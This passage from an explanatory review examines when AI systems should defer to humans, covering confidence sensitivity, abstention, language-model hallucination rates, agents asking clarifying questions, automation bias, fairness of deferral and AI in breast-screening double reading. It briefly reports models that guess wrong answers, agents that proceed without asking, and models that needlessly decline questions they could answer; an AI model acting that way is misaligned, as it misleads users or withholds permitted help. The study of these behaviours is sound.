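If a missed pneumonia is five times as bad as a needless treatment, the hospital should treat when the probability of pneumonia is above about 17%. At that threshold, a "yes" from the same radiologist changes the decision, so the radiologist is worth asking. *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* (Shah, Mandal and Azhar, 2026) proves more generally that the value of asking a person, before subtracting the cost of asking, equals the average improvement from the decisions that the person's answer would change.

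One study tested the idea with a chest X-ray AI and five radiologists who looked for five conditions, giving 25 radiologist-condition pairs. When all errors were equally bad, radiologists tended to improve the decision most on the X-rays where they most improved the AI's prediction (an average correlation of 0.48). When a false alarm was five times as bad as a miss, this link disappeared. In 18 of the 25 pairs, the radiologist's answers would not have changed any decision. Among the X-rays on which the radiologist and the AI disagreed most strongly, asking the radiologist would not have improved the decision in about 97%.

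Hospitals still have reason to ask radiologists. With equal costs, having a radiologist review the 50 most promising X-rays out of every 1,000 produced about 46 more correct decisions. That is a large gain, but the test favoured the radiologists because it treated the majority answer of the other four radiologists as correct. If all five made the same mistake, it was counted as a correct answer.

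Disagreement is a poor guide to which cases need a person. An organisation also has to know how serious each kind of error is and whether a human answer could realistically change the decision.

### When people and AI correct each other

The main objection to letting a more accurate AI decide alone is that it still makes mistakes, and people may be able to catch them. The psychologist Paul Meehl called cases in which a person rightly overrules a formula "broken leg" cases. A formula may predict that someone will go to the cinema tonight, but a friend who knows the person has just broken a leg has good reason to disagree.

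Campagner and colleagues prove that complementarity depends on such corrections. Their basic condition is that each side must be right in most of the disagreements decided in its favour. This assumes that people keep any answer the AI agrees with, but they also prove a version for people who sometimes change such answers. For the human and AI together to beat the AI alone, good decisions to overrule the AI must outnumber bad ones by more than any net loss from these changes. To beat the human alone, the same must hold for decisions to switch to the AI's answer.

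These conditions essentially just count the decisions that each kind of change improves or spoils. Researchers can use them to choose what to measure, but not to predict whether a new team will meet them.

Campagner and colleagues applied them to their seven clinical datasets, all of which used the human-first protocol. The kappas and the last two columns below are calculated from their published counts.

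| Task | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Clinicians after seeing AI | Kappa of errors | Clinician right, all disagreements | Clinician right, when keeping own answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spinal X-ray | 79% | 78% | 88% | 0.01 | 52% | 83% |
| Colorectal endoscopy | 77% | 73% | 80% | 0.36 | 58% | 79% |
| Ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 0.13 | 55% | 59% |
| Small-bowel inflammation | 78% | 81% | 80% | 0.37 | 43% | 49% |
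| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 0.04 | 44% | 46% |
| ECG | 59% | 70% | 66% | 0.34 | 32% | 41% |
| Risk of bleeding | 73% | 83% | 78% | 0.15 | 32% | 39% |

In the first three tasks, the clinicians' final answers were more accurate than both their own first answers and the AI's. The correlation between clinician and AI errors, measured by kappa, does not explain why. Errors on knee MRI scans were almost uncorrelated, yet the combination did worse than the AI alone, while in colorectal endoscopy the errors were much more correlated and the combination beat both. When clinicians and the AI make different errors, some can be corrected, but only if the clinician recognises which answer is wrong.

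How accurate the clinicians were compared with the AI, before they chose which answers to keep, mattered more. In all three successful tasks they were slightly more accurate than the AI, so they were right in most disagreements. In the other four they were right in fewer than half, so to beat the AI they had to be good at noticing when it was wrong. The knee radiologists were right in 44% of all disagreements and in 46% of those where they kept their own answer, which is hardly better than if they had picked which answers to keep at random.

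The spine and colorectal clinicians were much better at choosing, and theirs were the only two studies that used a real AI system; the other five simulated one. A real AI's mistakes may be easier to spot because they can have visible causes, such as a blurred image, that simulated mistakes may lack. This is only a guess from seven studies, and the X-ray study contained just 288 decisions, but it would be worth testing because simulated AIs are common in this research.

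In the colitis study, more than half of the clinicians' improvement came from cases in which they and the AI first gave the same wrong answer and the clinicians then changed theirs. The AI's answer can't have persuaded them to change, so a second look may have helped. The tie-break protocol would miss these corrections because it treats agreement as final.

Agarwal and colleagues' experiment offers some support for the "dominance trap", Campagner and colleagues' idea that a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. People spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when the AI gave it a 50% chance of being true. When the AI was confident that a statement was false, seeing its assessment also made people's own information slightly worse, lowering the accuracy they could have reached using that information by about 2.7 points, but this effect was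 close to zero across all statements.

How often the human is right when the two disagree may explain more. If a human is right 80% of the time, an AI is right 85% of the time and their errors are uncorrelated, the human is right in 41% of their disagreements. If the AI's accuracy rises to 95%, the human is right in only 17%. People would then have to be far more selective about when to overrule the AI, even if its accuracy had no effect on their effort or confidence. This fits the four failures, in which the clinicians often kept their own wrong answers.

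Even when an AI is more accurate than people, the two together can be more accurate than the AI alone. In Cabitza and colleagues' comparison of protocols, doctors who saw the AI's answer from the start beat the AI on knee MRI scans and ECGs, while those who gave their own answer first did not. Before replacing doctors with a more accurate AI, a hospital should therefore check whether the doctors would catch more of its mistakes under a different protocol.

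## Can doubtful cases be recognised, and do people handle them well?

Methods such as Chow's rule and CARE work only if the AI can pick out the cases it is likely to get wrong, and if people do better on those cases than the AI would have. Both conditions affect the same quantity. If the AI would be wrong on a share q of the cases it passes on, and reviewers are wrong on a share r of them, then

expected gain per query = q − r

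measured in errors avoided.

### Calibration and sensitivity

Calibration, the match between an AI's confidence and its accuracy, is of limited use for deferral because it doesn't show whether confidence is lower on the cases the AI gets wrong. An AI that is right on 85% of cases and reports 85% confidence on every one is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't be used to choose which cases to defer. If a badly calibrated AI reported 60% confidence whenever it was right and 55% whenever it was wrong, deferring every case below 58% would catch all its errors.

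*Metacognitive sensitivity* is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. *Beyond Accuracy* (Li and Steyvers, 2025) measures it with the AUC, here the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Rescaling the confidence scores can often fix poor calibration, but it does not change sensitivity because the cases stay in the same order.

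In Li and Steyvers' model, confidence, measured on a suitable scale, follows two overlapping bell curves, one for right answers and one for wrong ones. The next table applies the model to an AI that is right on 85% of 1,000 cases and passes the 100 it is least confident about to a human, who is right on 80% of those 100.

| AUC | AI's errors among the 100 cases | Human's errors | Expected gain per query |
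|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 15 | 20 | −0.05 |
| 0.76 | 45 | 20 | 0.25 |
| 0.89 | 70 | 20 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 | 98 | 20 | 0.78 |

The AI's overall accuracy is the same in every row. With no sensitivity, deferral adds errors because the AI hands ordinary cases to someone less accurate.

Li and Steyvers also derive how accurate a person and an AI can be together. Let h be the person's accuracy, m the AI's, and d the distance between the two bell curves in standard deviations. If the person decides whenever the AI's confidence is below the best cutoff, and the AI's answer stands otherwise, then

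accuracy = h[mΦ(t) + (1 − m)Φ(t + d)] + m[1 − Φ(t)]

t = [logit(h) − logit(m)]/d − d/2

where Φ(x) is the area under a standard bell curve to the left of x, and logit(p) is the logarithm of p/(1 − p). The first square bracket is the share of cases below the cutoff, so it also gives the queries per case if the AI defers those cases instead of giving advice.

The researchers tested the idea on 110 people, who watched coloured dots move down a screen for three seconds and judged which of four colours was the most common. Each person answered, saw an AI's answer and confidence, and could then change their answer. The researchers set the accuracy and sensitivity of the five AIs. The last column applies the formula to each group's accuracy before advice.

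| AI's accuracy | AI's AUC | People before advice | People after advice | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% | 66% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% | 71% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% | 75% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% | 82% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% | 78% |

The least accurate AI helped people as much as the best one, and far more than an AI that was right 11 percentage points more often but whose confidence did not indicate whether it was right. If these AIs deferred instead of advising, the AI with 55% accuracy would, by the formula, defer on 46% of cases and avoid about one error for every two deferrals. The AI with 66% accuracy and an AUC of 0.76 would defer on 29% of cases and avoid about one error for every six deferrals.

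An organisation will rarely face such a stark choice. Across 102 versions of open language models on a reading test, accuracy and AUC had a correlation of 0.84, so the more accurate models usually had more informative confidence too. Sensitivity also doesn't matter if the person knows nothing about the task, because following the AI is then always best.

### When abstaining raises accuracy

Sensitivity is an average, so a confidence score that works well on average can still fail over part of its range. Doku (2026), in *The Confidence Gate Theorem*, shows that raising the cutoff never lowers the accuracy of the remaining answers if and only if there are no *inversion zones*, which are bands of confidence where the AI is more accurate than on all the cases above the band combined.

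The proof is that raising the cutoff removes a band of cases, which raises average accuracy on the rest if the AI was less accurate on the removed cases and lowers it if the AI was more accurate on them. Doku admits that the condition requires little more than that higher confidence go with higher accuracy. It is useful because an organisation can test it on old cases before relying on a cutoff.

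Suppose an AI is right on 95% of the answers it gives with 70% to 90% confidence, but on only 85% of those above 90%. Raising the confidence cutoff below which people decide from 70% to 90% would lower the accuracy of the AI's remaining answers to 85%. It would also send people cases on which the AI errs only 5% of the time. If they err on 20% of those cases, every 100 sent to them would add 15 errors.

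Doku studied a system that assigned 10,000 hospital stays to one of 12 care pathways, and found that accuracy rose with each of five confidence bands, from 23% in the lowest to 94% in the highest. But the system was right on only 35% of all stays, and it reached 86% accuracy only when restricted to 8% of them. It would have been right on about 30% of the rest, so each query to a reviewer who is right 90% of the time would avoid about 0.6 errors. Nearly every query is therefore worth making, and the AI makes very few of them unnecessary.

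The test failed on film ratings when Doku trained a model on early ratings and tested it on later ones. Doku measured confidence by the number of earlier ratings the model had for the user and the film. Dropping the least confident 10% of predictions reduced the typical error from 1.027 to 1.021 rating points, but dropping 25% raised it to 1.035, worse than dropping none. People's tastes change, and a long record of old ratings doesn't show whose tastes have changed. When the model was tested on new users instead, abstaining more often steadily reduced the error, from 1.057 to 1.012.

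Doku calls uncertainty from a lack of data *structural* and uncertainty from a changing world *contextual*. Using recent ratings to update the cutoffs didn't solve the contextual problem, because the cases were already ranked in the wrong order. Training five copies of the model and treating disagreement between them as doubt worked better, reducing the error from 1.024 to 1.001. The evidence of failure comes mainly from this one dataset, but a hospital that replaces its scanner could plausibly face the same problem.

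### Guessing in current language models

Language models can abstain by saying that they don't know the answer. AA-Omniscience (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 6,000 factual questions across 42 topics and penalises wrong answers but not refusals. Its *hallucination rate* is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions that a model answers wrongly, answers only in part or declines.

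Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), which announced the test, reported that all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one. Models have improved a lot since then. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a hallucination rate of 51% for GPT-6 Astra, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with no loss of accuracy. The current results, in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, show rates of 4% for Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon.

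Claude Fable 5.2, the most accurate model, still guesses often. It answers 79% of questions correctly and has a net score of 67. If the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, the model gets about 12% wrong and declines or only partly answers about 9%. That implies a hallucination rate of about 57%, the share of wrong answers among the questions it doesn't answer correctly.

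For deferral, it is much better for a model to admit it doesn't know than to answer wrongly, because only the questions it admits it can't answer reach a person. Out of 1,000 questions, Fable 5.2 would pass on about 90 and get about 120 wrong. If a person is right on 80% of the questions passed on, about 138 errors remain. Suppose another model is right on only 700 questions but has a hallucination rate of 4%, so that it gets 12 of the other 300 wrong and passes on 288. With the same person answering those, about 70 errors would remain. The less accurate model would leave about half as many errors, but the person would have to answer about three extra questions for each error avoided.

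A model can have a low hallucination rate without good sensitivity if it declines every question that is slightly difficult for it, including those it would have answered correctly. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model judging by its name, has the third-lowest rate, at 8%. Every needless refusal uses a query on a case where q is low.

### Knowing when to ask

AI agents have a harder problem than models answering quiz questions, because doubts can come up halfway through a job. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, took 300 software and database tasks and removed or blurred three to five pieces of essential information in each. One database task asks for the number of "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". Agents could question a simulated human, which supplied the missing information if the question was about one of the gaps and otherwise replied that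 the question was irrelevant. The agents were asking for facts rather than decisions, but answering such questions takes up human time just as making decisions does.

The table shows four leading models from early 2026. A task counts as completed if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| Model and task | Completed with full information | Completed when it had to ask | Gaps it asked about | Questions that were relevant |
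|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex, database | 86% | 5% | 14% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4, database | 86% | 17% | 23% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, database | 89% | 35% | 59% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, database | 91% | 39% | 61% | 54% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, software | 67% | 2% | 24% | 57% |
| GPT-5.4, software | 67% | 1% | 27% | 52% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, software | 85% | 5% | 36% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, software | 69% | 9% | 35% | 26% |

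The GPT models mostly went ahead without asking. Gemini found more of the gaps in the database tasks but asked many vague questions. Claude was the best at asking questions on database tasks but the least precise on software tasks, where only about a quarter of its questions were relevant.

Trinh and colleagues combine the last two columns into one score, Ask-F1:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

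Precision is the share of questions that were relevant, and recall is the share of gaps that the agent asked about. An agent that asked 50 questions to resolve four of five gaps would have 80% recall but only 8% precision, for a combined score of 14.5%.

A task here needs all of its gaps filled, so a single useful answer can add very little. An agent that fills three of four gaps still fails the task and wastes the human's time. The gain from each question therefore depends on whether the agent also asks the remaining ones.

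Timing also affects how often an agent asks. Claude asked about 61% of the gaps in database tasks when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it could only read the task. A protocol that decides at the start whether to involve a person would therefore miss most of these doubts. Agents can probably get better at asking. Trinh and colleagues trained a smaller model to ask good questions, and it improved on both kinds of task, including the kind it had not trained on. Newer models may already do better than the four in the table.

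Confidence can also be least informative when an organisation most needs it. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) describes trivia tournaments in which 23 experienced players teamed up with 16 AI agents, built on older models such as GPT-4.1. When the players and an AI disagreed, the AI's stated confidence was close to useless for working out who was right. If that holds elsewhere, an organisation can't replace the second human in the tie-break protocol with the AI's confidence.

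The players did better at judging when to rely on the AI. They could mute an AI teammate for the rest of a game, and eight of the nine teams scored more points by muting it than they would have by leaving it on. Most muted too late, but they still captured 79% of the gain available with perfect foresight. People who can watch an AI's record may spot its weak subjects even when its confidence doesn't reveal them.

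### What people do with the cases they receive

Most tests of deferral use judgments that people made without AI and assume that people would judge deferred cases the same way. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, with 259 clinicians from nine US states. The cases were based on 45 real hospital patients with acute respiratory failure, which can be caused by pneumonia, heart failure, the chronic lung disease COPD, or a combination of these. Each cause has its own treatment, so the clinicians made three treatment decisions per patient.

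Each clinician judged three patients without AI and then six with it. The researchers randomly chose 125 clinicians to see all of the AI's predictions. For the other 134, they replaced the predictions likely to do harm with the message "the model defers to you". They picked these using the true diagnoses, withholding every wrong prediction and a few right ones (about 11% of those withheld). Because harmful predictions were recognised almost perfectly, the experiment could isolate how people respond to a deferral.

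These are the results for the predictions that the researchers had marked as harmful:

| | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the predictions prevented nearly all of the extra unneeded treatments but none of the extra missed treatments. Out of 100 decisions where a patient needed treatment, clinicians missed 31 without AI and 42 when the AI deferred. Missed diagnoses followed a similar pattern. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have taken a withheld prediction about a disease as a sign that the patient didn't have it, even though they had all confirmed beforehand that it didn't mean that.

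The rise in missed treatments is statistically significant, but the fall in accuracy from 62% to 55% is not. Clinicians always saw the cases without AI first, so tiredness could explain part of the change. Missed treatments rose by only 2 percentage points among clinicians who had used AI decision tools before, compared with 13 among the others. This suggests that training could help, although the first group was also older and included more physicians.

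The effect on the gain per query depends on how well the AI chooses cases. In this study q was 0.89, so clinicians who were wrong 45% of the time still avoided 0.44 errors per query. A simulation using their accuracy without AI would have predicted 0.51. No real AI chooses that well. If the AI were wrong on only half of the cases it passed on, and the clinicians' accuracy stayed the same, the predicted gain would be 0.12 and the actual gain 0.05. Even with that gain, passing on cases could do more harm than good if a missed treatment is worse than an unneeded one, as Jabbour and colleagues think likely for these patients.

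An earlier experiment found that announcing a deferral made people more accurate. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, asked 198 people recruited online whether photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. The AI had deferred on all 80 images, but what people learned about this varied from image to image:

| What people saw with the image | Accuracy |
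|---|---|
| Nothing about the AI | 58.4% |
| That the AI had deferred | 61.9% |
| The AI's prediction | about 56% |
| Both | about 59% |

Bondi and colleagues suspect that people who knew about the deferral expected a difficult image and concentrated harder. The AI's predictions did harm because they swayed people most when people were unsure, and people were unsure more often when the AI was wrong. When people saw a wrong prediction with no mention of deferral, their accuracy fell to 42%, well below chance.

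The two studies' results may differ because the wildlife AI deferred on the whole question, while the clinical AI answered some questions about a patient and left others blank. A blank next to two confident predictions is easier to mistake for a "no". Bondi and colleagues doubt that their exact results would carry over to other tasks, so an organisation would need to test its own message. The message is easy to change, and the best one in the wildlife experiment, where the AI was right on half the images, raised the gain per query from 0.08 to 0.12.

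The wildlife study also shows that a reviewer's overall accuracy can be a poor guide to their accuracy on deferred images. Individual volunteers had been right on about 96% of ordinary images. On deferred images, participants in the experiment were right about 66% of the time when the AI was right and 50% of the time when it was wrong, which is no better than chance. The researchers had selected images so that the AI was right on half of them, but it was right on 57.7% of the full deferred set. At the same accuracies, people would be right on about 60% of that set. Asking people about 100 of these images would therefore avoid only about 2 errors compared with accepting the AI's answers, or perhaps a few more with the best message.

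### Who gets deferred

Deferral can raise accuracy overall while lowering it for some groups. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding by Jones and colleagues (2021) that abstention can widen accuracy gaps between groups, and can even lower accuracy for a group that the AI already served badly. AIs tend to be less certain about groups with little training data, and their confidence may also be less informative for those groups.

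Suppose a lender's AI judges 900 applicants from a majority group and 100 from a minority:

| | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| AI's errors on all applicants | 90 of 900 (10%) | 30 of 100 (30%) |
| Cases passed on | 90 | 30 |
| AI's errors among those | 45 | 6 |
| AI's errors on the cases it keeps | 45 of 810 (6%) | 24 of 70 (34%) |

The AI's error rate on the cases it decides falls from 12% to 8%, and a check of all applicants together would not reveal a problem with the cutoff. But the gap between the groups' error rates grows from 20 percentage points to nearly 29, and minority applicants are three times as likely to wait for a person. If loan officers are wrong on 20% of the cases they receive, each query about a majority applicant avoids 0.3 errors on average, while queries about minority applicants avoid none. The lender would see this only if it ran Doku's test and measured q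 − r for each group separately.

Sargeant and colleagues examine whether such a system would be lawful in the UK, using hypothetical examples from consumer credit and content moderation. They compare withholding an uncertain prediction with *selective friction*, in which the human sees the prediction with a warning that confidence is low. A person makes the final decision in both cases.

Under the Equality Act 2010, a neutral rule can amount to indirect discrimination if it puts people with a protected characteristic, such as race or sex, at a particular disadvantage. A lender's confidence cutoff could do this by sending more of their applications to slower, less consistent manual review. The lender could defend the cutoff as a proportionate way to make accurate decisions, but Sargeant and colleagues expect that defence to fail if a warning would achieve much the same with less harm. If low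 confidence were a close proxy for a protected characteristic, the cutoff could be direct discrimination, which the lender generally cannot justify.

They prefer warnings, although they accept that these can also discriminate, for example if a loan officer treats low confidence as a mark against the applicant. Their paper contains no experiment, and the wildlife study gives some reason to doubt their preference. People in that study were about 59% accurate when they saw both the deferral and the uncertain prediction, which is the condition closest to a warning, and 62% accurate when they saw only the deferral. If loan officers responded in the same way, warnings would lead to about 3 more errors per 100 queries than withholding the prediction. A court comparing the two would need to know whether warnings also reduce accuracy in loan decisions, and which applicants the extra errors affect.

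## What breast screening shows about double reading with AI

In many breast screening programmes, two people already judge every case separately, and doubtful cases get a further review. Researchers have also tested AI in these programmes on hundreds of thousands of women, so screening is a good place to check the savings that simulations predict.

*Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023) describes ordinary double reading at a Stockholm hospital. Two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing each other's answers. If both call it normal, the hospital tells the woman her result is negative. If either calls it abnormal, two radiologists discuss the images and decide whether to recall her for more tests.

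That discussion is a form of *arbitration*, a further review that settles a disagreement between readers or confirms a positive finding. Some British centres arbitrate only disagreements, while others also review scans when both readers recommend recall.

Radiologists spend most of their screening work on women who don't have cancer. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* (Hovda, Holen and Hofvind, 2026) reports that in Norway in 2024, 7.2% of mammograms went to arbitration, 3.2% led to a recall and 0.63% to a cancer diagnosis. For every 1,000 women, radiologists therefore made 2,000 initial readings and held 72 arbitrations to find about six cancers.

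### Three ways to use AI

| Use of AI | What the AI does | What people read |
|---|---|---|
| Second reader | Replaces one of the two radiologists | One radiologist reads every scan, and people arbitrate |
| Triage | Gives each scan a risk score | One radiologist reads low-risk scans, and two read high-risk scans |
| Filter | Clears the lowest-risk scans alone | Radiologists read only the remaining scans |

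The first arrangement resembles the tie-break protocol, except that arbitrators usually see the earlier opinions and often work in pairs. A filter is a form of selective deferral.

*Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) reviewed 13 studies totalling about a million scans. Overall, screening with AI found about as many cancers as screening without it. Using AI for triage or as a filter usually cut initial readings by 44% to 70%, and arbitrations stayed level or fell in the studies that counted them. Using AI as the second reader halved initial readings but often sharply increased arbitrations, by 305% in one Australian study. Most of these studies simulated the new workflow from old readings, without anyone arbitrating the AI's findings.

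### AI as the second reader

Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, had people do the arbitration. They took 50,000 women's past mammograms from two London screening centres, leaving 45,602 after exclusions. One arm of the study used the two original human readers' decisions, and the other replaced the second reader with Google's AI. Working in pairs, 22 readers arbitrated 8,732 cases from the two arms. These arbitrators saw the earlier opinions, including the areas the AI had marked.

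| | Centre 1, two humans | Centre 1, human and AI | Centre 2, two humans | Centre 2, human and AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial human readings | 46,038 | 23,019 | 45,166 | 22,583 |
| Arbitrations | 891 | 2,158 | 2,558 | 3,125 |

Initial human readings fell by 50% for the scans the AI could process. It could not process 8.7% of the original scans, such as those of women with breast implants, and two people would still have to read those, so the reduction across all scans is nearer 46%.

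The same AI increased arbitrations by 142% at centre 1 (55 more per 1,000 women) and by 22% at centre 2 (25 more per 1,000). Centre 1 arbitrates only disagreements, and its human readers seldom disagreed. Centre 2 arbitrates every scan that either reader wants to recall, so it already had many arbitrations and the proportional increase was smaller.

### How long an arbitration takes

An arbitration takes more reader time than an initial reading, and Warren and colleagues assume that it takes five times as much. On that assumption, they estimate that the AI would reduce reading time by 40% overall (36% at centre 1 and 44% at centre 2).

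These percentages are somewhat too high. Warren and colleagues subtract the time for extra arbitrations from the time saved on initial readings, but then divide by the time for initial readings alone. The human readers' own arbitrations also take time and belong in the total. If an arbitration takes k times as long as a reading, then

share of reading time saved = (45,602 − 1,834k) / (91,204 + 3,449k)

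Two human readers need 91,204 initial readings and 3,449 arbitrations. Using the AI saves 45,602 initial readings but adds 1,834 arbitrations. If one arbitration takes as much work as five initial readings (k = 5), the saving is 34%. It falls to about 31% if we include the scans that the AI can't process and assume that they need arbitration as often as the others.

The multiple of five comes from an older British study, and Norwegian data suggest that it may be too low. Hovda and colleagues report an average of 41 seconds for a reading and 2 minutes 12 seconds for an arbitration. Because two or sometimes three radiologists attend an arbitration, Hovda and colleagues count 2.5, which means an arbitration takes about 8 times as much radiologist time as a reading. For their workload estimates, they allow 1 minute for a reading and 5 minutes for an arbitration, because some of the work happens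 outside the recorded period. With 2.5 radiologists, that gives a multiple of 12.5.

| Arbitration time, as a multiple of one reading | Time saved, centre 1 | Time saved, centre 2 | Time saved, both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46% | 46% | 46% |
| 5 | 33% | 34% | 34% |
| 8 | 24% | 27% | 26% |
| 12.5 | 13% | 20% | 17% |
| 20 | −4% | 12% | 6% |

A programme that counted only initial readings would expect to halve its work under any of these assumptions. With the Norwegian planning times, it would actually save about a sixth. In the Australian study, the AI sent an extra 15 of every 100 women to arbitration, so the saving would disappear once an arbitration took about seven times as long as a reading.

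Recalls can affect radiologists' time even more. Hovda and colleagues allow an hour of a radiologist's time for each recalled woman. Replacing one reader saves a minute per woman screened, so one extra recall for every 60 women screened would cancel the saving. In Norway, this would happen if the recall rate rose from 3.2% to about 4.9%. Even with no extra recalls or arbitrations, replacing one reader would save only about 4.5% of Norwegian breast radiologists' total working time, because they spend most of their day on other work.

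Neither study includes all the costs. Hovda and colleagues point out that licence fees, IT work, local testing and quality checks could use up much of what a programme saves.

### What the arbitrators did with the AI's findings

After arbitration, the human and AI together were about as accurate as two humans. They found 49.2% of cancers, compared with 48.0% for two humans, and correctly cleared 96.8% of healthy women, compared with 96.5%. The study formally tested whether the AI arm was less than 5 percentage points worse on each measure, and the AI arm easily met that standard. Five points is a loose margin for healthy women, since it would allow over 2,000 extra false alarms in this study, but the AI arm had slightly fewer false alarms than the two humans.

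The share of cancers found looks low because Warren and colleagues counted every cancer diagnosed within 39 months of the scan. They included *interval cancers*, which doctors found between screenings, and cancers found at the next screening, to see whether the AI could detect them earlier.

| | Two humans, before arbitration | Two humans, after | Human and AI, before arbitration | Human and AI, after |
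|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at the original screening (352) | 100% | 92.6% | 99.1% | 92.3% |
| Interval cancers (136) | 15.4% | 5.9% | 32.4% | 8.8% |
| Cancers found at the next screening (235) | 12.8% | 5.5% | 34.0% | 8.1% |
| Healthy women cleared | 91.3% | 96.5% | 88.2% | 96.8% |

Before arbitration, the first reader or the AI flagged 124 women whose cancers were found only later, while the two human readers flagged 51. Arbitration reduced these numbers to 31 and 21, removing most of the AI's advantage in finding cancers early. Many earlier studies only simulated arbitration.

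The arbitrators often had good reason to overrule the AI. They dismissed nearly 3,900 false alarms in the AI arm, which is why it had no more false alarms than the human arm. Among the 93 women with cancer whom the AI flagged and the arbitrators cleared, 84 had a recorded cancer location. In 36 of those, the AI had marked the wrong place, so the arbitrators had little reason to believe it.

In another 24 women, the AI had marked the cancer and nothing else. Arbitrators often compared the scan with an earlier one, which this AI doesn't do, and may have cleared some women because nothing seemed to have changed. Only one of the 22 readers had used AI before, so experience and feedback might help.

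These results partly answer a question that Berger and colleagues' simulations left open. People who know they are settling a dispute with an AI can still do it well enough to match ordinary double reading. But they have to find a few cancers among many false alarms, since 93% of all arbitrations in the study concerned healthy women.

### ScreenTrustCAD: two radiologists and an AI on every scan

ScreenTrustCAD, a Stockholm trial by Dembrower and colleagues, tested AI during real screening. Two radiologists and an AI independently read scans of 55,581 women. If any of the three flagged a scan, radiologists discussed it and could see the AI's findings. The researchers could then work out which cancers each combination of readers would have sent for discussion.

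| Initial readers | Cancers found |
|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 250 |
| One radiologist and the AI | 261 |
| AI only | 246 |
| Two radiologists and the AI | 269 |

Under "AI only", people still discussed every scan the AI flagged, so screening was not fully automated. Adding one radiologist as an initial reader found 15 more cancers, or one for every 3,700 extra readings. Adding a second radiologist found another 8, or one for every 6,900. These reading counts exclude the extra arbitrations. In Sossavi and colleagues' review, using all three readers increased the number of arbitrations by 38% compared with two radiologists.

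The trial can't show how many cancers all three readers missed, because women whom nobody flagged had no further tests.

The hospital replaced one radiologist with the AI in 2023. According to AuntMinnie's *AI successful in replacing radiologist in double-reading settings* (2024), the share of scans flagged for discussion rose from 7.4% to 8.7%, while the recall rate fell from 2.8% to 2.5%. Reading time fell by 36%. If that figure includes the discussions, each discussion took about seven times as long as a reading, which is close to the Norwegian measurements.

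AuntMinnie also reports that the detection rate rose from 4.8 to 5.5 cancers per 1,000 women. But dividing the article's counts of cancers by its counts of women gives rates of 5.7 and 5.8, so detection may hardly have changed. The article also compares two periods, which is weaker evidence than the trial.

### MASAI: triage in a randomised trial

MASAI, a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women, provides the strongest evidence because it randomly assigned women to AI-supported screening or ordinary double reading. The AI gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. For the higher scores, the radiologists also saw the areas the AI marked as suspicious.

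Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues counted 61,248 readings in the AI group, 44.2% fewer than the 109,692 in the control group. Sossavi and colleagues list roughly no change in arbitrations in their review, so this saving is less likely to shrink when a programme counts all the work.

*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (2026) also reports a higher detection rate with AI, at 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women compared with 5.0 without it. Detecting more cancers is not always a benefit, because screening can find slow-growing cancers that would never have caused harm. Interval cancers are a better test because they include the ones that screening missed.

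*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) gives the final results, which were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the counts as 82 and 93 interval cancers. The 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers with AI to 18% more, so the trial shows that triage is very unlikely to be much worse than double reading, but not that it prevents interval cancers.

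Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening found, was 80.5% in the AI group and 73.8% in the other group. In both groups, screening correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer. Most of the difference in sensitivity comes from the roughly 75 extra cancers found at screening in the AI group, which had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the other 64 or so would probably have been found at the next screening, and some might never have caused trouble. We can't tell from two years of follow-up how many were of each kind.

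MASAI tested the risk scores together with showing radiologists the suspicious areas, so it's also unclear how much each contributed. This doesn't matter much for a programme deciding whether to adopt the whole package. Lund University reports that many Swedish regions have already started using AI-supported screening.

Denmark's national programme has had similar results. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that AI-assisted reading raised detection from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 scans and reduced radiologists' workload by a third.

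### PRAIM: what a filter would miss

PRAIM, the largest of these studies, followed 461,818 women at 12 German sites (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection*). Radiologists chose for each scan whether to use AI. Two radiologists still read every scan, so the study did not reduce the number of readings.

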